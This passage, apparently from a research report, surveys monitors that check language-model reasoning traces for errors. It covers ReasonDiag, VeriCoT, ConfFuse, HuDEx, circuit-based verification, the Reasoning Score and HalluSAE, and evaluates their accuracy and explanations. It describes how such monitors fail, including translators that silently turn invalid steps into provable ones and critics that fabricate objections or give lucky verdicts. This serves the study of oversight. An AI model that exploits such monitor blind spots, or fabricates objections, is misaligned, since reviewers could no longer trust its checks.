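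For each checkable step, GPT-5 then reads the question and all the reasoning before that step, and lists the earlier steps that the step directly relies on. These links from premises to conclusions form a graph. In the Hubble trace, the subtraction's two premises are the question, which supplies 2025, and the step that supplies 1992.

These links are fairly reliable. The method comes from PARC, an earlier system that found 90% of premises in its own tests. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, built similar graphs with GPT-5.2, inspected 210 steps by hand, and found that 94% to 100% were correct, depending on the dataset. Those graphs came from error-free mathematics solutions, though, and a long trace that backtracks is probably harder. Even if a system finds each link 90% of the time, independently, it can follow an error through three links only 73% of the time.

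### Sources for facts and a solver for inferences

ReasonDiag checks facts with Loki, an open-source tool that breaks a step into simple queries, searches the web, and sorts the results into supporting, refuting and irrelevant evidence. For the Hubble date, the refuting evidence would be a page that gives 1990. A reviewer who clicks on the flagged step sees the evidence for and against it.

To check an inference, GPT-5 translates the premises and the conclusion into logical formulas, then into code for Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. The usual way to test an inference with a solver is to search for a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. For the Hubble subtraction, the conditions would be:

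launch = 1992

years = 2025 − launch

years ≠ 33

No values satisfy all three conditions, so 33 follows from the premises. If the trace had given 34, the last condition would be years ≠ 34, and the solver would find a counterexample, years = 33. The solver does not test whether 1992 is the right year.

Together, the two checks separate the original error from the step that inherits it. ReasonDiag colours the date red. It colours the subtraction green because the inference is valid, but outlines it in red because one of its premises is wrong. Unlike step scores or prefix scores, these marks show the reviewer which later steps to redo. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, has a related rule for its human labels. A later step that relies on an error counts as wrong, but it takes the error type of the original mistake. Under that rule, the Hubble subtraction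 would be a factual error and not an arithmetic one.

Premise links also help when an error becomes visible long after the model made it. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) argues that checking each step against the preceding text tends to find where a mistake shows, which may not be where it began. In one trace that Chen and colleagues gave to users, a digit-by-digit calculation of 97 steps, the model borrowed from the thousands digit but did not reduce it, and later arrived at an impossible digit of 10. A mathematics student started at the final answer, followed the red links backwards and found the borrowing error. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* proposes also checking whether the next part of the reasoning continues coherently from the current one. A live monitor that did this would have to delay each verdict until the next part arrived.

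### Missing and conflicting sources

ReasonDiag flags a step as a factual error if the search finds no source for it or finds sources that conflict. Chen and colleagues chose this rule to catch as many errors as possible. They argue that a missed error either misleads the reviewer or forces them to search the whole trace, while a false flag adds one check to a much shorter list.

ReasonDiag labels a claim a factual error whether a page contradicts it or no page mentions it. This rule makes sense for a tool whose users inspect every flag, but the label is misleading. A page that gives 1990 as the launch year refutes "launched in 1992", while an obscure true claim that no page mentions is only unconfirmed. Some users asked for a distinction between missing and contradicting evidence, which vLLM's HaluGate already makes.

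The list of flags can also be long, because flags spread along the premise links. In one test trace, the model correctly stated that any sum of consecutive integers is a difference of two triangular numbers (totals such as 1 + 2 + 3). The search returned a related claim with a different meaning, and Loki treated it as a refutation. ReasonDiag then flagged 18 steps in a row. Another run in the same trace covered 98 steps, so the two runs together included more than three-quarters of its 150 checkable steps.

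A reviewer could clear the run of 18 by rejecting one source, but only after noticing that the source is about something else. A monitor could reduce the problem by spreading flags only from refuted steps and marking the others as unconfirmed. That would not have helped here, because Loki reported a refutation.

### How accurate the flags are

Ten annotators labelled the checkable sentences in the 13 traces, which came from DeltaBench, a collection of long reasoning traces. Chen and colleagues compared ReasonDiag with two prompts that asked GPT-5 directly for errors. They calculated each measure per trace and then averaged across traces, so the F1 column cannot be calculated from the other two.

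| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 0.306 | 0.801 | 0.386 |
| GPT-5, yes-or-no prompt for each sentence | 0.432 | 0.658 | 0.470 |
| GPT-5, adapted DeltaBench prompt | 0.051 | 0.041 | 0.044 |

In an average trace, about seven in ten of ReasonDiag's flags were wrong, and it missed one error in five. The yes-or-no prompt had a better F1 and was much simpler. ReasonDiag's advantages are its higher recall and the evidence it attaches to its flags, but the recall advantage is uncertain because there were so few traces. ReasonDiag found a larger share of the errors than the prompt in seven traces, the same share in three and a smaller share in three.

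Spreading flags caused 44% of the false positives. One check can dismiss many of these flags at once, so the precision figure may somewhat overstate the burden that false positives place on a reviewer. But the evaluation scored only the flags, so it does not show how often the source or premise list behind a correct flag identified the actual mistake.

### What the interviews can establish

The formative study, which preceded ReasonDiag's design, surveyed nine people online. Eight said they reviewed reasoning traces sometimes or often, and eight were researchers, engineers or data scientists, so their habits may not be typical. One looked first at the plan, another at key assumptions and results, and a third for repetition, which they took as a sign that the model was struggling. Because reviewers started in different places, ReasonDiag lets users filter steps by role.

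Chen and colleagues then interviewed 16 people aged 18 to 31 from a local university, in fields including finance, engineering and biochemistry. In sessions of about 50 minutes, participants received a guided introduction, explored the tool and examined two traces while thinking aloud. Afterwards they rated the tool from 1 to 7. The average was 6.25 for locating errors and 6.00 for judging whether a solution was correct, but 5.44 for how clearly the overview showed errors spreading. One participant said that dense connecting lines made it impossible to tell which steps were linked.

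Interviews like these can show that people can learn the tool and which parts confuse them, but not that people catch more errors with it. Nobody did the same tasks with the plain trace, or with flags but no reasons, and the researchers report ratings instead of accuracy or time. Their conclusion that ReasonDiag helps "compared to reading plain texts alone" therefore has no direct support. Both traces also contained real errors, so the sessions do not show what happens when the tool marks a sound trace red.

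Participants could diagnose a factual error immediately when a refuting source was on screen. Logical errors took longer, and one participant said that finding the root cause still required a "fair amount of reasoning". The display may explain part of this difference. For a factual error it shows evidence about what is wrong, but for a logical error it lists only the premises, so the reviewer has to find the gap. A counterexample in plain words, such as "the premises allow 33, but the step says 34", would give the reviewer something definite to check.

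The second trace shows that premise links can be useful without a source. The question was about a New York Yankees player's 1977 statistics. The model first gave figures with phrases such as "but I'm not sure", and later steps repeated them as established facts. A participant followed the links and saw that the model had dropped the hedges without finding new evidence.

### Unstated premises and faulty translations

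ReasonDiag's logic check treats even a small unstated assumption as an error. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) shows how often ordinary reasoning would fail such a test. VeriCoT translates each step into logic and uses the Z3 solver to check whether the earlier steps imply or contradict it. If they do neither, a language model proposes a missing premise from the question, a supplied document or common sense, and VeriCoT runs the check again.

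In one example, Charlie was born in 2005, and a step in the reasoning is that he is at most 18 in 2023. The missing premise is that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. The reviewer sees this premise in plain language and can accept or reject it. A step that fails gets one of three labels: contradiction, ungrounded (no adequate premise found) or untranslatable.

The labels require care. The same premise, that Charlie is at most 18, would not contradict the step "Charlie is at most 15", because he could still be 15 or younger. The step would be ungrounded, although Feng and colleagues write that the premise would contradict it.

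When the system could not add premises, only 0.6% to 3.3% of traces passed, depending on the dataset. With added premises, 15% passed on tax law, 25% on biomedical questions and 45% on logic problems with explicit rules. Traces that passed had right answers more often than the rest, but failing was weak evidence of a wrong answer. On tax law, 80% of all answers were right, and the published rates imply that about 79% of those in failed traces were right.

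A trace can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, so a right answer does not prove that the flag was wrong. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a model critic rejected 181 of 195 selected traces with correct answers. Human reviewers checked eight of those rejections and agreed with all eight.

A solver's result also depends on the translation. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) distinguishes translations that do not run from those that run but have the wrong meaning. Failures to run are easy to notice, but a wrong meaning can produce a false flag or a false pass. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives the example of a translator that writes "like" in one formula and "likes" in another, which the solver treats as unrelated. In *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026), the translator sometimes omitted a limit that earlier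 text had set on a variable, which can make a sound step appear not to follow.

A false pass is worse for a reviewer because it comes with a proof. Cornish and colleagues tested for false passes using 12,784 reasoning steps from error-free solutions. They changed each step to make it invalid, then had eight systems translate both versions into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A faithful translation of an invalid step should be false, so if a prover could prove the translation, the translator had silently corrected the error.

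All four models specially trained for this kind of translation often made silent corrections to faulty steps. In one case, a step involved the equation 3ˣ = 5, and the translator declared x to be a whole number instead of a real one. No whole number satisfies the equation, and any conclusion follows from an impossible premise, so the faulty step became provable. The specialised model that translated valid steps best made the most silent corrections on the three harder datasets. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made far fewer, which supports using a general-purpose model like GPT-5 in ReasonDiag.

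If a Hubble trace contains 2025 − 1990 = 45, a translator with this habit could write 35 in the formula. The solver would then confirm a subtraction the model never made. A reviewer can guard against this by comparing the formula with the original step, but only if the monitor displays the formula in a readable form.

### Detectors that write an analysis

Other detectors give their reasons as prose. *Global-Local Confidence Fusion for Hallucination Detection in Mathematical Reasoning Task*, presented by Zhang, Gao and colleagues at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, describes one called the Global Hallucination Detection Model (GHDM). It reads a problem and its complete reasoning trace, writes an analysis of the steps, and gives a confidence between 0 and 1 that the reasoning is sound. This scale is the reverse of Lu and colleagues' step and prefix scores, where higher is worse.

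GHDM was trained on 55,425 pairs of assessments in which two models disagreed. A strong model, Qwen3-32B, assessed each trace with access to the reference solution, while a weak one, Qwen3-0.6B, assessed it without. When their confidences fell on opposite sides of 0.5, the pair became a training example, and GHDM learned to make the strong model's assessment more likely than the weak one's. The researchers kept a strong assessment only if its written verdict agreed with its score, but an assessment that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason can still pass this filter.

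A second system, ConfFuse, combines GHDM's confidence with the lowest step score from a process reward model:

combined confidence = 0.75 × GHDM confidence + 0.25 × lowest step score

ConfFuse reports a hallucination if the combined score is below 0.5. With a GHDM confidence of 0.6 and a lowest step score of 0.1, the combined score is 0.475, so ConfFuse flags the trace. If the GHDM confidence is 0.8 instead, the combined score is 0.625 and the trace passes, even though the lowest step score is still 0.1. The step score can change the verdict only when GHDM's confidence is between one-third and two-thirds. A reviewer who sees only the combined score could miss a step that the process reward model rated close to zero.

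The table gives F1 scores on school-level mathematics problems. The detector was trained on problems from GSM8K and MathQA, but not on any from ASDiv or SVAMP.

| Detector | GSM8K and MathQA | ASDiv | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process reward model, 7B | 0.769 | 0.802 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 0.805 | 0.836 | 0.876 |
| GHDM-8B, score only | 0.795 | 0.719 | 0.810 |
| GHDM-8B, analysis and score | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.886 |
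| ConfFuse-8B | 0.859 | 0.871 | 0.898 |
| DeepSeek-R1 as judge | 0.854 | 0.868 | 0.883 |

ConfFuse performed about as well as DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Writing the analysis also improved GHDM's verdicts, especially on new problems, which is a good reason to generate it. But better verdicts don't show that the analysis is a correct explanation, and Zhang and colleagues evaluated only the verdicts and confidences.

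HuDEx, by contrast, has scores for its explanations. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained HuDEx, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, to detect hallucinations and explain them. It works on finished responses in dialogue and question answering, not on reasoning traces. For most of the datasets, a larger model, Llama 3 70B, wrote the training explanations, and the researchers kept those whose verdict matched the known label. HuDEx classified 89.6% of responses correctly on a question-answering set, compared with 86.6% for GPT-4o. On FaithDial, a set of dialogues based on source texts, HuDEx's accuracy fell to 58.8% and GPT-4o's to 50.6%.

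GPT-4o then graded the explanations for factuality and clarity, with a maximum of 3 points for each.

| Dataset | Factuality, HuDEx | Factuality, Llama 3 70B | Clarity, HuDEx | Clarity, Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 2.12 | 1.93 | 2.41 | 2.30 |
| Question answering | 2.30 | 2.42 | 2.52 | 2.15 |
| FaithDial | 2.22 | 2.59 | 2.42 | 2.45 |

On question answering, HuDEx had the higher total even though its explanations were less factual, because GPT-4o rated them clearer. Gaining clarity at the expense of accuracy is bad for a reviewer, who is more likely to believe a false explanation when it is clear. GPT-4o's ratings can also be wrong, and in the detection tests it was less accurate than HuDEx on all four datasets HuDEx had trained on. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that HuDEx's explanations may themselves contain hallucinations when it has no source text and has to rely on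 its own knowledge.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

A detector can flag a faulty step and still give a reason that has little to do with the fault. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when models choose the better of two answers and explain their choice. On 245 difficult items, the reason identified the relevant error or criterion in only 44.4% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's correct choices, compared with 83.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A test that counted only correct verdicts would hide this large gap. However, this task differs from monitoring a trace, and another model graded the reasons.

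In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), reviewers classed 30% to 75% of a weak judge's correct rejections as "lucky" because the judge had not done the work to justify them. The critics' errors in the same analysis included fabricated objections to correct answers. On the Hubble trace, a lucky critique might correctly reject the answer 33 but cite a nonexistent mistake in the subtraction. A human reviewer who redid the subtraction and found it correct might then dismiss a valid alarm.

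A cited source may be real and still not support the claim attached to it. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, altered citations in American court opinions and legal briefs, then gave models the cited text and asked whether it supported the claim. When Verma substituted an unrelated case, 14 model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the errors. When only the page number within the same case was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The models tended to accept a page on the right topic even if it did not support the claim. When told to verify that the cited page supported the claim, they caught more errors but also raised more false alarms.

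The triangular-number flag in ReasonDiag was the reverse mistake, because Loki treated a page that was only on the right topic as a refutation. In both cases, showing the exact passage beside the claim would make the mismatch easier to see than linking to a whole document, which would give the reviewer a lot to read.

### What a reviewer can check alone

| Reason | What the reviewer can check | What remains on trust |
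|---|---|---|
| Source passage | Whether it addresses the claim and gives 1990 | That the search did not miss better sources |
| Calculation | Whether 2025 − 1992 is 33 | That no earlier input is wrong |
| Premise link | Whether the later step uses the earlier one | That no important link is missing |
| Solver result | A counterexample, or premises in plain language | The translation into logic |
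| Written critique | Any specific fact, quotation or calculation in it | Everything else, including whether it explains the score |

When a monitor flags a factual error, the source passage is the strongest reason it can show, provided the reviewer can judge the source. For an arithmetic error, a short calculation is better still, because the reviewer can check it without relying on an outside authority. A premise link shows the reviewer where to look, but not that anything is wrong. The solver checks the formulas rigorously, but many reviewers cannot read them.

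A written critique can cover errors that premises and sources miss, such as a misread question. It can also include a source or a calculation, and its value to a cautious reviewer depends mostly on these. A reviewer can look up "Hubble launched on 24 April 1990" in seconds, but "This date is inconsistent with the historical record" gives them nothing to check, even though it sounds reasonable.

### Delay and cost

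ReasonDiag makes one GPT-5 call per step to find the premises, and two more to translate a step and write the solver code. Its test traces averaged 90 checkable steps, so an average trace would need about 270 calls, plus the web searches, if every step went through the solver. Running calls in parallel would reduce the delay but not the cost. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that traces of more than 100 steps increase the delay.

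Some of these reasons could be produced during generation. Finding a step's premises requires only the question and the preceding text, so links to them could appear shortly after the step. Comparing the output with a source that is already available, as HaluGate does, is also fast enough. Wang and colleagues' monitor uses a second model to write a short reason after every step, which can keep pace if that model is quick enough. ReasonDiag's role labels and section summaries use the complete trace, and GHDM and HuDEx also need the finished text.

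Open web searches and translations into logic are better run after a step has been flagged. A fast probe could score every step, and the monitor could then run these slower checks only on a flagged step and its direct premises. For a step with two premises, that would take about nine GPT-5 calls instead of 270. But an error that the probe misses would never reach the slower checks, so for an important answer, a team could run them on the whole trace before anyone relies on it.

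## Evidence from inside the model

If a model writes that Hubble launched in 1992, neither a source nor a probe can explain why. A source can show that the correct year is 1990, and a probe score of 0.9 means only that the step resembles faulty steps in the probe's training data.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, try to break hidden states down into features people can understand, such as "multiplication" or "a year in the 1990s". If a monitor could show which features led to a false step, a reviewer could see the cause of the error as well as its probability.

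### Tracing a step through the model

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) introduces Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), which uses such features to judge individual reasoning steps by Llama 3.1 8B.

Each layer of the model has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the numbers for each token separately. The MLPs are hard to interpret because a single number can contribute to many unrelated concepts. For each MLP, the researchers trained a transcoder, a substitute network that learns to produce the MLP's output from the same input. The transcoder has 131,072 features but can use at most 128 of them at a time, which pushes each feature towards a single meaning. The researchers replaced the MLPs with the transcoders and ran each step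 through the modified model.

From this run the researchers built an attribution graph, a map of which parts of the computation influenced which others. Its nodes are the tokens in the text, the active features and the most likely next tokens, and each link has a weight showing how strong the influence is. Part of a graph might link a "*" in the problem to a multiplication feature, and that feature to "Multiply" as the next word. The researchers kept only the nodes and links that accounted for most of the influence on the prediction, for example 80%.

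A classifier then scored the step using a numerical summary of the graph. The summary includes how many features were active, how strongly and in which layers, how densely the nodes were connected, and how short the path was from the input to the prediction. It does not include what the features mean, so a CRV score alone explains no more than a probe's score does. For an explanation, a person has to open the graph and interpret it.

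### Accuracy on three kinds of problem

The researchers tested CRV on generated arithmetic and Boolean (true-or-false) expressions and on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. A larger Llama model labelled the steps, and for the generated expressions the researchers kept only labels that a program confirmed. They discarded all steps after the first error, so the results do not cover steps that build on an earlier mistake.

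| | Arithmetic | Boolean | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps that were wrong | 1.2% | 0.2% | 6.6% |
| CRV, AUROC | 0.925 | 0.759 | 0.702 |
| Best other method, AUROC | 0.765 | 0.588 | 0.626 |
| Linear probe, AUROC | 0.542 | 0.529 | 0.559 |
| Correct steps flagged when CRV catches 95% of errors | 37% | 79% | 80% |

CRV had the best AUROC on all three sets, but the last row shows that it would be little help to a reviewer who needs to catch nearly every error. In 1,000 GSM8K steps, about 66 are wrong. To catch 63 of them, CRV would also flag about 744 correct steps, so about 8% of the steps it flagged would be wrong, compared with 6.6% if every step were flagged.

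The comparison probably overstates CRV's advantage over probes. Lu and colleagues' probe reached 0.88 on the same model, though on different tasks, while the linear probes in this comparison did little better than guessing. On two of the three sets, the linear probe worked best at the token embedding layer, which comes before the model has done any computation. Those probes could have learned little more than which words tend to appear in faulty steps.

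CRV also transferred poorly between tasks. In the next table, each row is a training set and each column is a test set.

| Trained on | Arithmetic | Boolean | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.925 | 0.616 | 0.570 |
| Boolean | 0.696 | 0.759 | 0.444 |
| GSM8K | 0.551 | 0.458 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.905 | 0.652 | 0.706 |

When trained on GSM8K alone, CRV performed close to chance on the other two sets. Training on all three restored most of its accuracy. One classifier can therefore learn several kinds of error, but it needs labelled examples of each. A general-purpose monitor would be used on many kinds of question it had no examples of.

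The timing of the graph affects what it can explain. The researchers normally build it at the last token of a step, when any error is already in the text, so it traces what the model is about to write next. When they built it just before the step instead, AUROC fell to 0.860 on arithmetic and 0.687 on Boolean problems but stayed at 0.703 on GSM8K. A graph from before the step can't reflect a mistake the model has not yet made, so on GSM8K the classifier may mostly detect that the model is having difficulty. That could serve as an early warning but would not explain a particular error.

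Building a graph for every step takes orders of magnitude more compute than running a probe. Zhao and colleagues present CRV as a scientific instrument and say it is too computationally intensive for practical, real-time checking.

### Repairing an error by changing one feature

A graph can suggest an experiment, which a probe's score cannot. In one example, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It computed 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the other 7, and reached 105. CRV flagged the multiplication step. The researchers found an unusually active feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplication. They went back to the point just before the error, set that feature to zero and let the model continue. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and 7 × 21 = 147, which is correct.

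In another example, the model evaluated −(5 + (4 × 9)). It correctly reached 41 inside the brackets but then subtracted it from −1, giving −42. When the researchers increased the activity of a multiplication feature, the model multiplied 41 by −1 and got the correct answer, −41.

Changing one feature changed the answer, which is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation between features and errors would be. But a feature in the last layer acts almost directly on the choice of the next word, so switching it off may only have stopped the model from writing "Multiply" at that point, without showing why the model had ignored the brackets. The researchers call the work a proof of concept and describe only two successes. They do not say how often such repairs fail, whether changing an unrelated feature would also have worked, or how many correct solutions the same change would spoil.

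### The Reasoning Score

Comparing the predictions of different layers takes less compute because it needs no transcoders. *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison to estimate whether a model is reasoning or just matching a familiar pattern. The machine-learning conference ICLR published the work in 2026 as *Mechanistic Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, but the figures below are from the 2025 version.

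After its last layer, a model converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. A technique called the logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer, to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. The Reasoning Score measures how far the predictions of several later layers are from the final one:

Reasoning Score = average of JSD(final prediction, prediction at layer j)

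The average covers all tokens in the step and the chosen layers. JSD is Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the final layer gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. An earlier layer with the same probabilities contributes 0, and one that gives 10% and 90% contributes 0.37.

Previous research suggested that early layers mostly pass information along and later layers do more of the reasoning. If so, a low score means the late layers added little, so the model was probably matching a pattern. But Sun and colleagues also treat very high scores as a bad sign, which they call overthinking, so a reviewer can't assume that a higher score is better.

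To test the low end, they added an irrelevant remark to each of 300 GSM8K problems. In correct solutions by a distilled DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, steps that GPT-4o judged to have been misled by the remark scored lower than the others. This fits the theory, but repetition is a simpler explanation. A misled step probably repeats words from the remark, and repeated words may be easy to predict several layers early, however the model is reasoning.

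The evidence for overthinking comes from traces already labelled as hallucinated. When the score jumped to a very high level in these traces, the step at the jump was often wrong, while the step before it was usually right. This doesn't show how often very high scores occur in sound traces.

### From the Reasoning Score to a detector

The detector adds up four measures, each with its own weight:

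- the average Reasoning Score
- how much the score fluctuates in the first half of the trace, calculated as its standard deviation divided by its mean
- how much the last quarter of the trace attends to earlier steps with unusually low or high scores
- how closely high scores coincide with high perplexity

For the fluctuation measure, early scores of 2, 2, 2 and 2 give 0, while 1, 3, 1 and 3 give 0.5.

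Sun and colleagues built a test set of errors hard for people to see. They removed wrong traces with obviously illogical reasoning and aimed to keep those that human annotators accepted as correct after three to eight minutes. The table gives AUROC for whole traces from the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Detector | Mathematics | Science | Questions linking several facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues' detector | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
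| GPT-4o as a critic | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

The detector scored between 0.73 and 0.76 on a 14-billion-parameter model. These are useful results on errors that had misled people, but the set is small, with only 57 mathematics questions. The researchers also chose new weights for each subject and model.

In five of the six tests on single traces, the best weight for the average Reasoning Score, which measures depth of reasoning, was zero. In those tests, the detector relied instead on how the score changed and which steps the model attended to. A display that gave "shallow reasoning" as the cause of a flag would therefore usually be wrong.

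A monitor could show the Reasoning Score after every step. The full detector needs the finished trace, because where the first half ends and the last quarter begins depends on the trace's total length.

### Linking features to kinds of error

In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) try to detect errors and identify their type. They study short factual answers by Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 42 layers, rather than reasoning traces. They extract features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Unlike a transcoder, which imitates part of the model's computation, a sparse autoencoder only describes a hidden state.

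For each layer, the researchers measured the squared distance between an answer's features and the average features of true answers. Up to layer 22, false answers were hardly further from that average than true ones, but between layers 23 and 35 the gap grew about twentyfold. They compared this to a phase transition, such as water freezing, and looked in those layers for the features responsible.

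They ranked each feature by how much it favours the wrong answer over the right one:

push towards the error = activation × (effect on wrong token − effect on right token)

Suppose a feature has an activation of 2, and each unit of activation adds 0.8 to the model's score for the wrong answer, "1992", and 0.1 to its score for the right answer, "1990". The feature's push towards the error is 2 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 1.4. This calculation requires the right answer, so it can only be done during training. HalluSAE keeps the 100 features with the largest push, and a simple classifier then uses their activations to estimate whether a new answer is false.

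HalluSAE was trained on HaluEval, and on held-out answers from that set it had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.84 for HaloScope, an earlier detector that uses full hidden states. On TriviaQA, a different set of questions, the scores were 0.80 and 0.79, so the advantage nearly disappeared. The paper is inconsistent about some results, giving the TriviaQA figure as 0.80 in one place and 0.84 in another. Running the model with HalluSAE takes about 2.3 times as much compute as a normal run, which makes it far more practical than CRV.

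From the 50 highest-ranked features, the researchers picked out four that each matched a recognisable pattern of errors.

| Feature | Kind of error | Hallucinations among the ten texts that activated it most |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 27, number 9659 | Gives the year as 1993 | 10 |
| Layer 28, number 87984 | Shifts a number, for example by four years | 10 |
| Layer 23, number 71479 | Confuses people in the same field, such as Tesla and Edison | 9 |
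| Layer 24, number 35793 | Confuses celebrities, such as Tolkien and Rowling | 10 |

This is close to what a reviewer would want for the Hubble trace. "This looks like a substituted year" is more useful than "90% likely wrong" because the reviewer then knows to check the year.

But the researchers selected these features because they were most active on hallucinated answers, so the last column mostly reflects the selection. The first feature may simply represent the year 1993. If few questions in the data had 1993 as the right answer, it would look like a sign of error. One could test this directly by asking questions whose correct answer is 1993 and checking whether the feature becomes active. The researchers also call their features causal, but unlike Zhao and colleagues, they did not change any of them to see whether the error went away.

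### How features get their labels

A dictionary identifies each feature only by a number, so someone has to decide what the feature means. Researchers usually collect texts that activate the feature and look for what they have in common. With tens or hundreds of thousands of features, they leave most of this work to language models. One model reads the texts and writes a label. Another, or sometimes the same one, uses the label to predict which new texts will activate the feature. If it predicts well, the label gets a high score.

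Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *DECODE* that this process is circular, because language models both write and evaluate the labels and there is no correct label to compare them with. Their system, DECODE, helps experts find bad labels by showing labels from three language models side by side, with three scores for each and examples of the texts that activate the feature. Agreement between the models makes a label more credible, although the models may share a bias.

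DECODE separates problems with a feature's label from problems with the feature itself. A label may miss a pattern in the wording, such as a shared word ending, or in the context, such as a topic or tone. A better label would fix either problem. No label can be accurate if the texts that activate the feature have nothing in common, or if two features divide one concept arbitrarily between them. For example, two features might each respond to an arbitrary half of all mathematical terms. Each looks like a clean "mathematics" feature on its own, so testing features one at a time does not reveal the problem.

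A label can also correctly describe the texts that activate a feature but fit other texts that don't activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested this on features from a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B. They showed a language model 15 texts that activated a feature and had it write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. For example, a feature that responds to "watermelon" in the original texts should also respond in new sentences about watermelons.

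Most features responded well to the new texts, but some with excellent interpretability scores did not. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for interpretability, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. The new texts did not cause these failures. Human judges rated 79% of 62 texts that had failed to activate their feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it.

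About 6% of these well-labelled features missed at least half of the cases they should have caught. The share could be higher among all features, because Tian and colleagues tested only features that were fairly common and still responded to short extracts. This excluded about four in five of those they sampled from this dictionary. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries, falling from between 0.92 and 0.94 with about 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. One known reason is that a general feature can fail to respond when a more specific one responds instead, such as an "algebra" feature in place of a "mathematics" feature.

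Automatic labels were also sometimes too general. When the researchers added a feature's label to the instructions for writing new texts, the model's texts were less likely to activate the feature than when it was given only the examples. The researchers did not test transcoders, so the sensitivity of the features in CRV is unknown. Chen, Fan and colleagues also did not report a sensitivity test for their four error features.

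### Debugging a model and checking an answer

Internal evidence is most useful to a developer, who has access to the model's weights, can wait for a slow analysis and can test a suspected cause. For the premature multiplication, a developer could collect a hundred similar errors, switch off the same feature in each, and count how many answers become correct. Doing the same with a hundred correct solutions would show how many become wrong. If the label "multiplication" were wrong, the experiment would probably reveal it.

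A developer can also use an internal measure to improve training without being sure what it means. Sun and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a reward for higher Reasoning Scores, up to a limit. Its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions was 41.4%, compared with 35.9% after the same training without the reward. The gain on competition mathematics was smaller, from 77.0% to 78.8%.

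This evidence is much less useful to a reviewer who has to decide whether an answer is right. The quickest way to check 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) is to work it out, and a graph of active features would only give the reviewer more to read. The reviewer can open a source or redo a subtraction, but can't test whether a feature's label is accurate. No one has tested any of these methods with reviewers who had to judge answers.

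The exception could be a short hint about the kind of error, such as "possible wrong year", if developers first tested the feature on new examples of both right and wrong years. A false hint would lead the reviewer to do one unnecessary search. Without a hint, the year could still be wrong, because a feature with a sensitivity of 0.5 does not activate in half of the cases its label describes.

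## How to test whether the evidence is right

A highlight on "1992" in the Hubble trace can cover the wrong words or appear too late. The marked step may have no effect on the answer, or the detector may have reacted to something other than the error. Each of these failures needs its own test, because a monitor can pass one test and fail another. Most of the tests compare the monitor's output with labels, so a team should check the labels first.

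### Errors in the labels

*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines six datasets in which people marked the hallucinated phrases, or spans, in model-written text. The 6,461 responses include summaries, translations, biographies and answers to questions, but no reasoning traces. One of the detectors compared, GPT-5-mini, reasoned about each response and then listed its unsupported phrases. It found at least part of 7,542 of the 10,066 marked spans (75%) and missed the other 2,524. GPT-5.4 attributed 64% of these misses to labelling errors, such as marks on text that the source supported, and most of the rest to claims that went slightly beyond the source.

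If GPT-5.4 sorted the marked spans correctly, about 1,615 of them should not have counted, and the detector found 89% of the rest. But no person checked the sorting, and GPT-5.4 comes from the same developer as the detector, so the two models may overlook the same errors. The analysis also covers only spans that annotators had marked. If the detector flagged an error that annotators had missed, that correct flag lowered its measured precision. To measure both problems, experts could relabel a random sample of the text without seeing the old labels or the detector's output.

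Annotators also follow different guidelines, and some mark much longer phrases than others. A detector trained on the RAGTruth dataset had an F1 of 0.84 on summaries from that dataset, but 0.32 and 0.36 on summaries from two others. In one of those two, annotators marked 47% of the words, compared with 3% in the RAGTruth summaries. Older models wrote much of that text, so the errors also differ, but some of the drop may come from the change of annotators.

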